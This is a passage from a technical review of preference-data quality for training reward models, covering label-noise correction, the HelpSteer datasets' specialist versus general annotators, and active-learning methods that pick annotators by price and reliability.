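With p = 0.7, the correction multiplies the loss on the observed label by 1.75 and subtracts 0.75 times the loss on the opposite label. On average, the result equals the loss on the true label. Dividing by 2p − 1 also magnifies random variation, so the correction removes the distortion but doesn't restore the lost information.

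Noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to estimate each item's error rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes a single known rate, which in practice the developer would tune by trial and error. Pan and colleagues instead estimate a rate for each item using a few clean labels, which they suggest getting through expert audits or repeated annotation. Their method matches noisy items with clean ones of similar content and adjusts the rates until the corrected labels resemble the clean ones. They report that this produces more accurate reward models than earlier correction methods, though they worked with ratings of single answers, not comparisons. An expert label used this way helps correct many cheap labels, so it can be worth much more than the rule suggests. But the method assumes that an item's label is more likely to be right than wrong, which is false for questions that most of the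 crowd gets wrong.

Narrow coverage is a different problem, because the labels may all be correct. A reward model trained only on cooking questions learns little about cardiology, even if every label is accurate. Shen and colleagues found that training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave higher scores on the benchmark RewardBench than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, and that adding more data of the same kind sometimes lowered scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on the part of HH-RLHF about harmlessness and attacks on the model. It matched people's preferences in ordinary chat only 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Combining all the public datasets they tested didn't solve the problem. The mixture averaged 68.9, while the best single dataset reached 69.4.

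Scale improves reward models on some tasks more than others. *WorldPM* (2025) describes reward models trained on up to 15 million comparisons from public forums. With more data, they got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers, and the larger models also improved on questions with a definite answer. Scores on subjective preferences showed no such trend, perhaps because forum users' tastes differ from those of the people who labelled the tests.

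The choice of answers to compare matters as well as the choice of prompts. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes a trade-off between comparing answers that differ clearly in quality and having enough comparisons to link all the answers. It recommends concentrating on the comparisons that matter most for the model's intended use.

An expert who labels the developer's existing comparisons makes fewer random mistakes and can correct a bias that experts don't share, but doesn't extend coverage to new prompts. At the prices used earlier, $15,000 buys 1,000 expert labels or 25,000 crowd labels, so if comparisons cost little to produce, the crowd can cover 25 times as many prompts. Experts can widen coverage by writing prompts from their own work, such as a cardiologist's questions about drug interactions, but spending ten minutes on a prompt doubles the expert's cost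 for that comparison.

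## Small specialist-labelled datasets against larger general ones

Published datasets show that a small, carefully labelled dataset can train a better reward model than a crowd-labelled one fifteen times its size. They don't show that specialist annotators are the reason, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers, instructions and amount of checking. HelpSteer3-Preference, which has separate specialist and general parts, gives mixed results. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which one reward model is trained on experts' labels and another on crowdworkers' labels for the same comparisons.

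### From 160,000 comparisons to 10,000

In 2022, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a set of about 160,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues describe it as a first-generation dataset with simple prompts, answers from a few models that were weak by later standards, and crowdworkers under limited quality control. Their team at Nvidia then built a series of much smaller datasets with far more checking.

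*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the second dataset in the series, used about 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the vendor Scale AI. At least three people rated both answers to each prompt on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. Two more joined if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Reviewers checked every rating at least twice, and the vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with others. About half of the ratings were discarded, which left 10,681 pairs of answers.

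The team then trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on several datasets and tested the results on RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% overall, against 73.9% for the one trained on HH-RLHF. The HH-RLHF model was slightly ahead on ordinary chat (94.4% against 91.3%) but far behind on difficult chat comparisons (54.6% against 80.3%) and on reasoning (65.6% against 90.7%).

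This isn't evidence for specialists. The HelpSteer2 annotators lacked coding expertise, so the team filtered out prompts containing code. The reward model still did well on RewardBench's reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. Some of that score may be spurious. Wang and colleagues later pointed out that the correct and incorrect mathematics answers are formatted differently, so a reward model can learn to recognize the format without checking the mathematics.

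The difference in cost is also smaller than the difference in size. If the team discarded half of all ratings and kept three per answer, it paid for roughly 128,000 ratings, or 64,000 readings of a pair. If HH-RLHF needed only one label per comparison, it took 2.5 times as many readings, not 15 times. Each HelpSteer2 reading probably took longer too, because annotators graded both answers on all five qualities. Wang and colleagues attribute the result partly to those grades, because they give the reward model more information than a choice between two answers.

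HH-RLHF did better on the part of RewardBench made up of older preference datasets, scoring 68.8% against 66.5%. Who labels a test can easily determine which training set looks better. *TIGER* (2026), a study of how to generate research ideas, trained a separate reward model on the scores of each rater, including three language models. On ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5, the reward model trained on Haiku's own ratings beat the one trained on GPT-5.6 Terra's by 9.0 percentage points. The same test with Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a lead of 8.4 points. If experts label the test, a reward model trained on expert labels could gain a lead of that size without being better for anyone else.

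HelpSteer2-Preference uses the same material but asks annotators to choose between the two answers. Scale AI had three to five people grade each comparison, with negative grades favoring the first answer. Wang and colleagues discarded a comparison if its three closest grades spanned more than two points. For example, they would discard one graded −3, −1, 2 and 3, because the three closest grades, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This rule removed about 10% of comparisons and left 9,125. Of those, 22% averaged out to a tie, leaving 7,118 for training and validation. The team therefore paid for roughly four to seven labels per usable comparison.

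### Degree-holders against general annotators

HelpSteer3-Preference followed in 2025 with 40,476 comparisons and over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. It kept the three to five labels and the filtering, but hired different people for each of its four parts:

| Part | Comparisons | Source of prompts | Extra requirement | Vendor | Special instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | WildChat | None | Scale AI | None |
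| STEM | 4,918 | WildChat | Degree in a relevant subject | Scale AI | None |
| Code | 8,857 | ShareGPT | Software engineering work | Scale AI | Assess comments and coding style |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | ShareGPT | Fluency in the language | Translated | Penalize answers in the wrong language |

WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with chatbots. Wang and colleagues started with the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model each time and trained reward models on each part and on several mixtures. The scores below are percentages of comparisons ranked correctly. The last two columns cover only the programming questions in each benchmark.

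| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 77.1 | 69.7 | 63.1 | 59.5 |
| STEM | 78.4 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 66.7 |
| Code | 73.5 | 72.0 | 65.5 | 54.8 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 66.8 | 59.5 |
| General, STEM and Code | 79.9 | 73.7 | 69.3 | 66.7 |
| All four parts | 78.5 | 68.9 | 66.1 | 71.4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 | 63.7 | 54.8 |

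The cleanest comparison here is between the STEM and General parts, because they share a vendor, prompt source and guidelines. The STEM part, with 4,918 comparisons labelled by degree-holders, did about as well as the General part, which has 3.8 times as many. On RM-Bench, STEM nearly matched all four parts combined. On JudgeBench, General led STEM by three of the 350 pairs.

At this scale, extra comparisons of the same kind seem to add almost nothing, so a small STEM set could match a large general one even if its annotators were no better. HelpSteer2-Preference also comes from general annotators and has only about 7,000 usable comparisons, yet it scored 77.3% on RM-Bench, slightly above the much larger General set. The best version of the General reward model had been trained on at most 12,800 comparisons. The table is therefore weak evidence that one degree-holder's label is worth nearly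 four general ones.

The subject scores don't suggest that expertise explains the lead either. RM-Bench averages four subjects, and the STEM model's overall lead of 1.3 points comes entirely from code, where it was 5.4 points ahead. Under the guidelines, STEM annotators had to skip any task that required coding. In mathematics, where a science degree should help most, the two reward models scored 79.9% and 79.8%. On JudgeBench's mathematics questions, the STEM model scored 75.0% and the other model 82.1%, a difference of about four pairs.

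The two pools may also have differed less than their names suggest. The United States supplied 57.3% of the annotators for the General part and 58.9% for the STEM part, and the shares from Britain, Canada and Australia were almost identical. In the Code part, only 25.3% were in the United States, with large groups in India and Egypt. Scale AI may have drawn its general and STEM annotators from much the same workforce, in which case some of the general annotators probably had science degrees. After filtering, agreement was no higher among the STEM degree-holders (weighted kappa 0.894) than among the general annotators (0.896).

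Even on the most favorable reading, the STEM labels would be poor value at the prices in the earlier example. If a specialist's label cost 25 times as much as a general one, the STEM set would cost 6.6 times as much as the General set and produce a reward model of about the same quality. But the actual price ratio was probably much lower, because the general labels came from trained annotators at Scale AI, not the $12-an-hour crowdworkers in that example.

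### Software engineers who lost on code

The most surprising result in the table is the 54.8% that the reward model trained on the Code part scored on JudgeBench's coding questions. Software engineers labelled all 8,857 comparisons in that part, yet the model did worse on code than one trained on labels from people working under guidelines to avoid code.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause was their instructions, which asked the engineers to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. JudgeBench takes its coding problems from programming contests, where only correctness counts. RM-Bench's code problems are similar, and their solutions often have no comments.

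Other results fit this explanation. The Code reward model had the highest score on RM-Bench's easy comparisons (94.0%), where the correct answer is also the more elaborate one. On the hard comparisons, where the correct answer is the less elaborate one, it scored 52.2%, against 67.5% for General and 70.1% for STEM. Engineers also mentioned length or detail in more of their written justifications than general annotators did (38.0% against 31.3%), and used words about correctness in fewer of them than STEM annotators did (55.1% against 62.4%).

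The explanation remains a guess, because nobody had the engineers relabel the comparisons with correctness as the only criterion. The published percentages are also consistent with a test of just 42 coding pairs, of which the Code model got 23 right and the General model 25. A difference of two pairs is far too small to show that engineers' labels are worse. On the code section of RM-Bench, the Code model was instead 2.4 points ahead of the General model.

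The Code model scored 72.0% on JudgeBench overall, higher than the model trained on any other single part. Its advantage came from general knowledge questions, where it scored 74.0% and the General model scored 63.6%. The engineers' labels therefore helped most on a subject unrelated to their profession, while the degree-holders' labels helped most on code. This suggests that the reward models did not mainly learn the annotators' subjects from the four parts.

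The results differ slightly when the parts are combined. Removing the Code part from the full dataset raised the RM-Bench code score from 66.1% to 68.4% and left JudgeBench coding unchanged at 71.4%. Removing either STEM or General lowered JudgeBench coding to 61.9%, a drop of about four pairs. A developer who wanted a reward model for contest problems would therefore have done no worse without the engineers' labels. Leaving them out might still have made the model worse at judging whether a company's code is readable, which the engineers were hired to assess and neither benchmark measures.

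### Everything else that changed

The reward model trained on the Multilingual part, whose annotators needed no subject knowledge beyond the language, had the best RM-Bench score, 82.4%. It scored higher because it was less biased towards long answers. When both answers were concise, it preferred the correct one 84.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the model trained on the three English parts. When the wrong answer was longer, the Multilingual model dropped to 78.3% and the English one to 59.8%.

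Several causes could explain this, and the datasets don't separate them:

- **Vendor.** Scale AI's annotators tended to call one answer "better", while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators, intentionally or not, to give stronger verdicts.
- **Prompts and answers.** The Multilingual prompts came from an older collection and may be easier. The answers were also shorter, at 1,157 characters on average against 1,734 in the General part and 2,101 in the Code part.
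- **Guidelines.** Only the engineers had instructions about comments and style.
- **Annotators.** Their qualifications, countries and habits all differed between the parts.

The vendor's grading habits matter more than usual here because of how the team trained its reward models. It multiplied the loss on each comparison by the strength of the preference:

Loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

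Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pool that chooses the stronger ratings more often therefore gets more weight in a mixture, whether or not its labels are more accurate. This may be one reason all four parts together scored lower on RM-Bench than both the English mixture and the Multilingual part.

HelpSteer3-Preference also leaves out the work developers pay specialists most to do. Its guidelines required annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset can't show what a physician's or a lawyer's label is worth. Its STEM prompts came from ordinary chatbot users, and many may not need a degree to judge.

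The Multilingual reward model beat the English one on RM-Bench, but the English one produced the better language model when used for training. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, a Llama model's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 after training with the English reward model, but only to 69.8 with the Multilingual one. Training with an older reward model built on HelpSteer2-Preference raised it to 80.7. Specialists had labelled about 42% of the English comparisons, so their labels may have contributed to the lead over the older model. But the runs used different prompts, and the chosen version of the language model had trained for 430 steps with the English reward model and about 100 with the older one. Wang and colleagues didn't report results for a language model trained with the STEM or Code part alone.

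In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on a large general dataset of 155,577 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. They tested it on 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and code, labelled by qualified annotators or automatic checks. The average loss was 0.6631, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives every answer a 50% chance. This means the reward model typically gave the correct choice a probability of about 52%.

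The votes were more useful than that figure suggests. Driss and colleagues used a second set of 6,796 technical comparisons to find out which votes helped. Their method repeatedly trains the reward model, calculates how a small change in each vote's weight would affect the loss on the technical set, and adjusts the weights accordingly. With the new weights, the same votes brought the test loss down to 0.5572, or a typical probability of 57%. Arena visitors and the technical annotators judged different kinds of questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the original failure was due to the visitors' bad judgment.

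It does suggest a cheap use for specialist labels. With about 33,000 votes and a limited supply of technical comparisons, the best plan at every budget was to reserve 250 technical comparisons for setting the weights and add the rest to the training data. This beat training directly on all the technical comparisons. At $15 a label, 250 specialist labels cost $3,750 if each comparison needs only one.

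### The same comparisons with different annotators

A fair test would have specialists and crowdworkers label the same set of comparisons, train a reward model on each group's labels, and compare the models. A second version would give both groups the same budget, so that the crowdworkers could label more comparisons. No study of either kind seems to exist, at least among preprints on preference data.

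One reason is that few datasets allow it. *Whose Gold?* considered two other datasets besides MultiPref and MT-Bench but had to reject both. In PRISM, each conversation has only one participant, so no two people rate the same item. The public version of HelpSteer2 gives combined scores without identifying the annotators.

MultiPref has two expert and two crowd labels for every comparison, but researchers who trained reward models on it mixed the expert and crowd labels. *ResponseRank* picked one of the four labels at random for each comparison to imitate ordinary data collection. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared training on every individual label with training on the combined verdict. Skywork-Reward-V2 changed the information and tools its annotators had, but not the kind of annotator.

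The nearest experiment comes from medicine and doesn't involve preferences. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used language models, supervised by physicians, to correct the answer key of a benchmark of medical calculations. The researchers then trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on the same questions, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the corrected ones. Both started at 28% accuracy, measured against physicians' answers. The model trained on the original answers reached 38.4% and the one trained on the corrected answers reached 51.9%, so the corrections more than doubled the improvement.

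That is a large effect from labels alone, and it shows that the design works. But it is little help in choosing between specialists and a crowd, because the original answers weren't a crowd's preferences and language models did much of the correcting. Calculations also have right answers, so a wrong label does far more harm than a difference of opinion about two acceptable replies.

Without a direct test, researchers rely on more general arguments. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites earlier work for the view that reward models often already outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality annotations can improve them further. If so, for many tasks crowd labels are no longer useful at any price. The HelpSteer3 results neither confirm nor refute this view, because even HelpSteer3's general annotators worked under much stricter controls than an ordinary crowd.

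The missing experiment would be cheap, because the MultiPref labels already exist. It could sensibly follow the design of *ResponseRank*, which held out 2,000 comparisons for testing and repeated its training with 30 different random splits. It should test the two reward models against each pool's labels separately, because *TIGER*'s reward models strongly favored their own raters. For a test at equal cost, $4,800 would buy 8,000 crowd labels at $0.60 or 320 expert labels at $15, and MultiPref has enough of both.

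A crowd-labelled dataset would probably be more useful than an expert-labelled one with 1/25 as many labels. Two MultiPref experts gave different labels on half of the comparisons, so one expert label could be as useful as 25 crowd labels only if the crowd's labels were close to random. The smaller expert dataset might be more useful for comparisons that only a specialist can judge, but testing that would require paying both groups to label a new dataset.

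## Algorithms that choose an annotator by price and reliability

A developer with access to both specialists and crowdworkers can split the budget between them, using an algorithm to choose, one label at a time, which item to label next and which annotator should label it. Most such methods come from classification, where annotators sort items such as emails into fixed categories, and a few papers extend them to reward learning. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations or small datasets. When two researchers tried active selection on real crowd preferences in 2026, it did no better than picking comparisons at random.

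### Choosing the item and the annotator together

Active learning uses a model to help choose its own training data. The algorithm starts with a few labelled items and a large pool of unlabelled ones, picks the item whose label should improve the model most, and retrains the model once it has the label. The most popular rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the item for which the current model's prediction is least certain. For a spam filter, it would pick an email with a predicted 50% chance of being spam over one with a 99% chance.

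Ordinary active learning assumes a single annotator who is never wrong, always answers and always charges the same. Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, dropped these assumptions. They scored every possible purchase, meaning an item paired with an annotator, and bought the ones with the highest scores until the budget ran out. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, restate the three scores they used:

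- If annotators may not answer: value of the item × chance of an answer / money already spent on that item
- If annotators may be wrong: value of the item × chance of a correct answer / price
- If annotators charge different prices: value of the item − price

An item has a high value if the model is unsure about it and about many similar items. The algorithm first spends part of the budget on items typical of each cluster in the data to estimate how often each annotator answers and is right.

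Wray and Zilberstein tested these rules on two public datasets, one of emails and one for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Each rule beat random choice in the simple situation it was designed for. They then tried three annotators who differed in every respect at once:

| Annotator | Answers | Right when answering | Price | Chance of an answer / price | Chance of being right / price |
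|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 1% | 0.01 | 50 | 1 |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.01 | 1 | 50 |

Only A is useful, but the rule for unanswered questions selects B and the rule for wrong answers selects C. Subtracting the price favors B and C equally. Wray and Zilberstein's method keeps a running estimate of how many labels in the dataset are correct and plans several purchases ahead. It matched or beat the older rules in all five of their scenarios.

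Dividing accuracy by price is a poor way to choose an annotator even if everyone answers, because someone who guesses is still right half the time. At $0.60 a label, a guesser scores 0.83 per dollar, while a specialist who is right 90% of the time and charges $15 scores 0.06. Replacing accuracy p with (2p − 1)² corrects this by giving the guesser a score of zero. The specialist then scores 0.04, and a crowdworker who is right 70% of the time and charges $0.60 scores 0.27.

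### Annotators who are reliable on some items

A crowdworker may be excellent on some items and hopeless on others, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (2015) presents an algorithm that uses these differences to buy as few labels as possible from the strong labeler, whose answers it treats as correct. In each round, the algorithm finds the items on which the classifiers not yet ruled out disagree, since only those need labels. It buys both a weak and a strong label for a sample of these items and trains a second model, the difference classifier, to predict where the two labels will differ. It then buys strong labels for the items where this model predicts a difference and weak labels for the rest.

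*Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* proves that its algorithm needs fewer strong labels if the weak labeler agrees with the strong one on a constant fraction of the items near the boundary between categories. Training the difference classifier adds little to the total number of strong labels in realistic cases. If the two labelers agreed on 60% of the borderline items and the difference classifier perfectly identified the other 40%, the strong labeler would have to label only that 40%.

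This method suits systematic mistakes, which the (2p − 1)² rule can't handle. For example, a classifier can learn that crowdworkers mislabel physics questions when one answer is long and confident, but it can't predict which labels a distracted worker will get wrong, because those mistakes follow no pattern.

Nguyen, Wallace and Lease (2015), in *Combining Crowd and Expert Labels using Decision Theoretic Active Learning*, tested their method on real labels from both crowd workers and experts, which they believed nobody had done before. The task was to screen medical papers for a systematic review, which gathers all the evidence on a clinical question. Reviewers, usually physicians, may read thousands of abstracts to find the roughly 5% that qualify, and missing a relevant paper is much worse than including an irrelevant one.

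Their algorithm has two options at each step. It can buy five crowd labels for a new abstract, or buy an expert label for an abstract that the crowd has already labelled. It never sends a new abstract straight to the expert. For each option it computes

Score = (expected loss now − expected loss after the label) / price

The expected loss is the estimated total penalty for mistakes in the collection, including mistakes by a classifier that labels the remaining abstracts. To estimate it, the algorithm uses the abstracts with both kinds of label to learn how often crowdworkers are right about relevant papers and about irrelevant ones.

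For example, suppose 5% of papers are relevant, each crowdworker is right 80% of the time, and missing a relevant paper carries a loss of 10, compared with 1 for including an irrelevant one. If three of five workers vote to include a paper, the chance that it is relevant is still only 17%, because relevant papers are rare. Following the majority and including it has an expected loss of 0.83. If two of five vote to include it, the chance is 1.3%, and excluding it has an expected loss of 0.13. Both votes are nearly split, but an expert's check is worth more than six times as much on the first paper, leaving aside its effect on the classifier.

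The algorithm picks an option at random, with higher-scoring options more likely to be chosen, so that it keeps exploring and can later correct for having chosen an unrepresentative sample. Nguyen and colleagues report that the method consistently beat simpler strategies.

The algorithm makes two assumptions that don't carry over to preference labels. First, it treats experts as infallible, which is reasonable for screening, where they agree 96% to 97% of the time. On MultiPref, two experts gave different labels on half the comparisons, so the algorithm would overestimate the benefit of an expert label. Second, it counts every wrong label as an error in the final dataset. That is appropriate for a test set, but a reward model can learn from many labels that are individually unreliable.

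*Active Learning from Crowds* also chooses among annotators of varying expertise, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it doesn't consider their prices. *Cost-Effective Active Learning from Diverse Labelers* (Huang and colleagues, 2017) considers both expertise and price. It assumes that annotators with higher overall accuracy charge more, but that a cheap annotator may still be accurate on particular items. Its rule multiplies an item's usefulness by the annotator's estimated accuracy on that item, then divides by the annotator's price. It estimates accuracy from similar items with known labels, so a nurse could get the questions about wound care and a cardiologist those about arrhythmia. Huang and colleagues found that the rule made better use of a budget than rival methods on standard datasets and real crowd labels. However, because the rule divides plain accuracy by price, it gives too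 much credit to cheap annotators who guess.

### Mistakes that depend on the gap in quality

Research on reward learning usually describes an annotator's reliability by a number called rationality, β:

P(annotator picks A) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

In the Boltzmann model, an annotator with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very high β almost always picks the answer with the higher reward. With β = 1, the model becomes the Bradley-Terry formula. Unlike a fixed accuracy, β implies that an annotator makes more mistakes when the two answers are close in quality.

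The mistakes can therefore reveal how large the gap is. If an annotator with a known β picks A 95 times out of 100, A is probably much better. If they pick A only 60 times, it is probably only slightly better. The Fisher information that one label carries about the gap is

Information per label = β² × s × (1 − s)

where s is the chance that this annotator picks the better answer. On a close comparison s is near 1/2, so the break-even price ratio is the square of the expert's β divided by the crowdworker's.

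The table applies this to a specialist with β = 1.10 and a crowdworker with β = 0.42. At a gap of two points, the specialist is right 90% of the time and the crowdworker 70%, as in the earlier examples.

| Gap in reward | Specialist is right | Crowdworker is right | Crowd labels worth one specialist label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 90% | 70% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 96% | 78% | 1.4 |
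| 4 | 99% | 84% | 0.6 |

When the gap is large, the specialist almost always gives the same answer, which shows that A is better but not by how much. One crowd label then provides more information about the gap than one specialist label. The specialist's advantage is greatest on close comparisons, but even there it is far smaller than the price ratio of 25.

The conclusion depends on the Boltzmann model. If a crowdworker picks the worse answer because it is longer, or clicks the wrong button one time in ten, the mistakes depend much less on the difference in quality between the answers. An algorithm that treats them as evidence that the difference is small will learn the wrong reward.

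### When a less reliable annotator teaches more

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a rule for choosing which annotator to ask. The paper calls annotators teachers and assumes that every teacher's β is known. The learner keeps a probability for each possible reward function. It draws two items at random and, for each teacher, calculates how either answer would change those probabilities and how far from the true reward function it would then expect to be. The learner then asks the teacher whose answer has the highest value of information, which is the expected reduction in this error.

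The rule ignores prices, but a developer can divide the improvement by the price, as Nguyen and colleagues do. The specialist in the table costs $15 and the crowdworker costs $0.60. If the developer thinks answers A and B are equally likely to lead by two points, the best guess for the gap is zero, with an expected squared error of 4.

| | Specialist | Crowdworker |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error after one label | 1.44 | 3.36 |
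| Improvement | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Improvement per dollar | 0.17 | 1.07 |

Barnett and colleagues' rule would select the specialist, because the specialist's answer brings four times the improvement. Per dollar, however, the crowdworker brings more than six times as much improvement as the specialist. The specialist would be better value only if a specialist label cost less than four crowd labels, which is also the threshold under the (2p − 1)² rule.

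Now suppose the developer already knows that A is better, but thinks a lead of three points and a lead of five are equally likely. The best guess is four, with a squared error of 1. The specialist would pick A at least 96% of the time in either case, so their answer reduces the expected error by only 0.013. The crowdworker would pick A 78% of the time if the lead is three points and 89% if it is five. Their answer reduces the expected error by 0.023, so the less reliable annotator is the better choice even if both charge the same.

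But both improvements are tiny. A developer who can choose the comparison would do better to ask about a pair whose winner is unknown. The advantage of unreliable annotators therefore matters most when the algorithm can't choose the comparisons, as in Barnett and colleagues' experiment.

That experiment simulated 21 teachers with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they served vegan food. Across 100 reward functions, with 100 questions each, choosing teachers by the value-of-information rule gave a more accurate estimate of the reward than always asking the most rational teacher, always asking one with β = 1, or picking a teacher at random. The rule tended to choose highly rational teachers at first, to learn which features were good or bad, and less rational ones later, to learn how much each feature mattered.

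These teachers were little like crowdworkers. Given the range of rewards in the simulation, a 20-point gap between two restaurants was ordinary. At that gap, even a teacher with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero, is right 98% of the time. The experiment therefore mostly compared nearly perfect teachers with even better ones, so it doesn't show that a developer should prefer a crowdworker who is right 70% of the time to a specialist.

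### Deciding when an answer is worth buying

The methods so far assume that the developer will spend the whole budget on labels. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, also let the algorithm decide whether to ask anyone at all. Their Hidden Utility Bandit describes a system that must act and learn at the same time. At each step it has two options:

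- It takes an action, which produces an item. The system sees the item but not its utility, meaning how good it is.
- It pays a teacher to compare two randomly chosen items. Each teacher has a known β and a known price.

The system tries to maximize the total utility of its actions minus what it pays for answers, with later steps counting for less.

In the main example, a program recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. One conference publishes 80% applied papers and 20% theory, and another publishes 20% applied papers and 80% benchmarks. If applied papers are worth 8 points to the student, benchmarks 5 and theory 1, the conferences average 6.6 and 5.6 points per paper, so the first conference is better. If applied papers are worth only 6, the averages become 5.0 and 5.2, and the second is better. The program therefore has to learn how much the student prefers applied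 papers to benchmarks, not only that they do.

Active Teacher Selection is their algorithm for this problem. It keeps probabilities for the possible utilities and for how often each action produces each item. Before each step, it simulates many sequences of actions and answers, then takes the step with the best average result. It buys an answer only if that answer could improve later choices by more than its price.

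Freedman and colleagues tested the algorithm on 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. It earned more than methods that collected answers for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped learning. Those methods are closer to how developers normally train reward models. The algorithm also did much better when it could choose the teacher than when it got one at random.

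The choice of teachers makes this result less impressive. The three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. By the Boltzmann formula, the professor with a β of 0.01 picks the more relevant of two papers only 52% of the time, even when their relevance differs by seven points. The methods that stopped learning could ask only this professor. Some of the algorithm's lead may come from access to the one accurate professor. None of the professors charged anything in this test, so the only downside of asking a question was losing a chance to recommend a conference.

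In a separate test with prices, the professors charged in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. As the researchers raised all three prices, the algorithm made fewer queries, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

They also applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial, with medical tests in place of human teachers. A symptom survey cost $1.20 (β = 0.36), an antigen test $42 (β = 1.32) and an RT-PCR laboratory test $62 (β = 2.54). By the rule for close comparisons, the laboratory test is worth about 50 surveys and costs as much as 52, while the antigen test is worth 13 surveys and costs as much as 35. The algorithm found the best vaccine with few tests. A method that vaccinated at random earned slightly more because it spent nothing on tests, but it never learned which vaccine worked.

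Freedman and colleagues also give formulas for the number of answers the system needs, but a developer shouldn't budget with them. The upper limit is

Answers needed ≤ r × (1 − p) / (p × κ)

where r is the number of correct answers required, p is the accuracy of the least accurate teacher on the hardest comparison, and κ is the desired confidence. If r is 100, p is 0.9 and κ is 0.95, the limit is about 12 answers, which can't possibly include 100 correct ones. The limit also falls as the desired confidence rises. The lower limit has a sign error in its proof and becomes negative whenever κ is greater than p. Neither error affects the experiments.

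The algorithm would also be hard to scale to a reward model for language, because it tracks explicit probabilities over a small table of possible utilities, while a reward model can have billions of parameters. Freedman and colleagues suggest replacing the table with approximate methods, but call this a significant engineering challenge.

### Finding out who is reliable

All of these rules depend on each annotator's reliability, which a developer has to estimate. Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate it from repeated answers to the same comparison. If P is the share of times an annotator picks the worse item, then ln(1/P − 1) gives the annotator's reliability, β, on a scale shared by all annotators who answered that comparison. In simulations with two annotators, at β = 0.01 and β = 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, which the researchers consider accurate. This corresponds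 to a typical error of about 0.25, which is large for an annotator whose true β is 0.01.

Estimating an annotator's reliability also costs money. Measuring a crowdworker's accuracy to within nine percentage points takes about 100 comparisons with known answers, or $60 in wages at $0.60 each. If the worker then labels only 300 more comparisons, the check adds $0.20 to the price of each, an increase of one third. Individual estimates therefore make sense mainly for annotators who stay for a long time. When the crowd keeps changing, a developer may have to settle for the pool's average accuracy.

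An algorithm can reduce this cost by learning about annotators while it collects useful labels. *Efficiently Learning the Accuracy of Labeling Sources for Selective Sampling* estimates a range for each annotator's accuracy and stops asking those whose range is too low. Annotators with few labels have wide ranges, so the method does not drop them too early. On some datasets, it needed less than half as many labels as asking everyone to reach the same accuracy, and less than a third as many as asking annotators at random. The annotators all cost the same, so these savings came from avoiding inaccurate ones.

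*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model and estimates each annotator's reliability at the same time. It uses the Boltzmann model but replaces β with a separate trust value for each annotator. Training raises the trust value of an annotator who agrees with the current reward model and tends to move a guesser's value toward zero. If an annotator is consistently wrong, the value can become negative, which reverses their labels so that the reward model can still learn from them. Annotators don't have to label the same comparisons, which saves the cost of redundant labels.

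As with Dawid-Skene weighting, a majority of annotators can mislead the method. The formula would fit the labels equally well if every trust value and reward changed sign. All annotators start with equal influence, so the larger group determines which signs the method chooses. In synthetic tests where most annotators were reliable, it chose the correct signs about 99% of the time. But a single trust value can't describe someone who is reliable about cooking but not about cardiology. Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. It doesn't take prices into account.

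### Active selection on real crowd labels

The most relevant test on real preferences examined which comparisons to label, not whom to ask. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty. Each method chose comparisons by their information gain:

Information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

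H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 for a prediction of 50% and 0 for complete certainty. The averages are over many reward models that all fit the labels so far. If half of these models give A a 95% chance of winning and the other half give it 5%, the information gain is 0.71. If they all give it 50%, the gain is zero, because the models all rate the answers as equally good. Uncertainty sampling scores these two cases the same and would waste money on the second.

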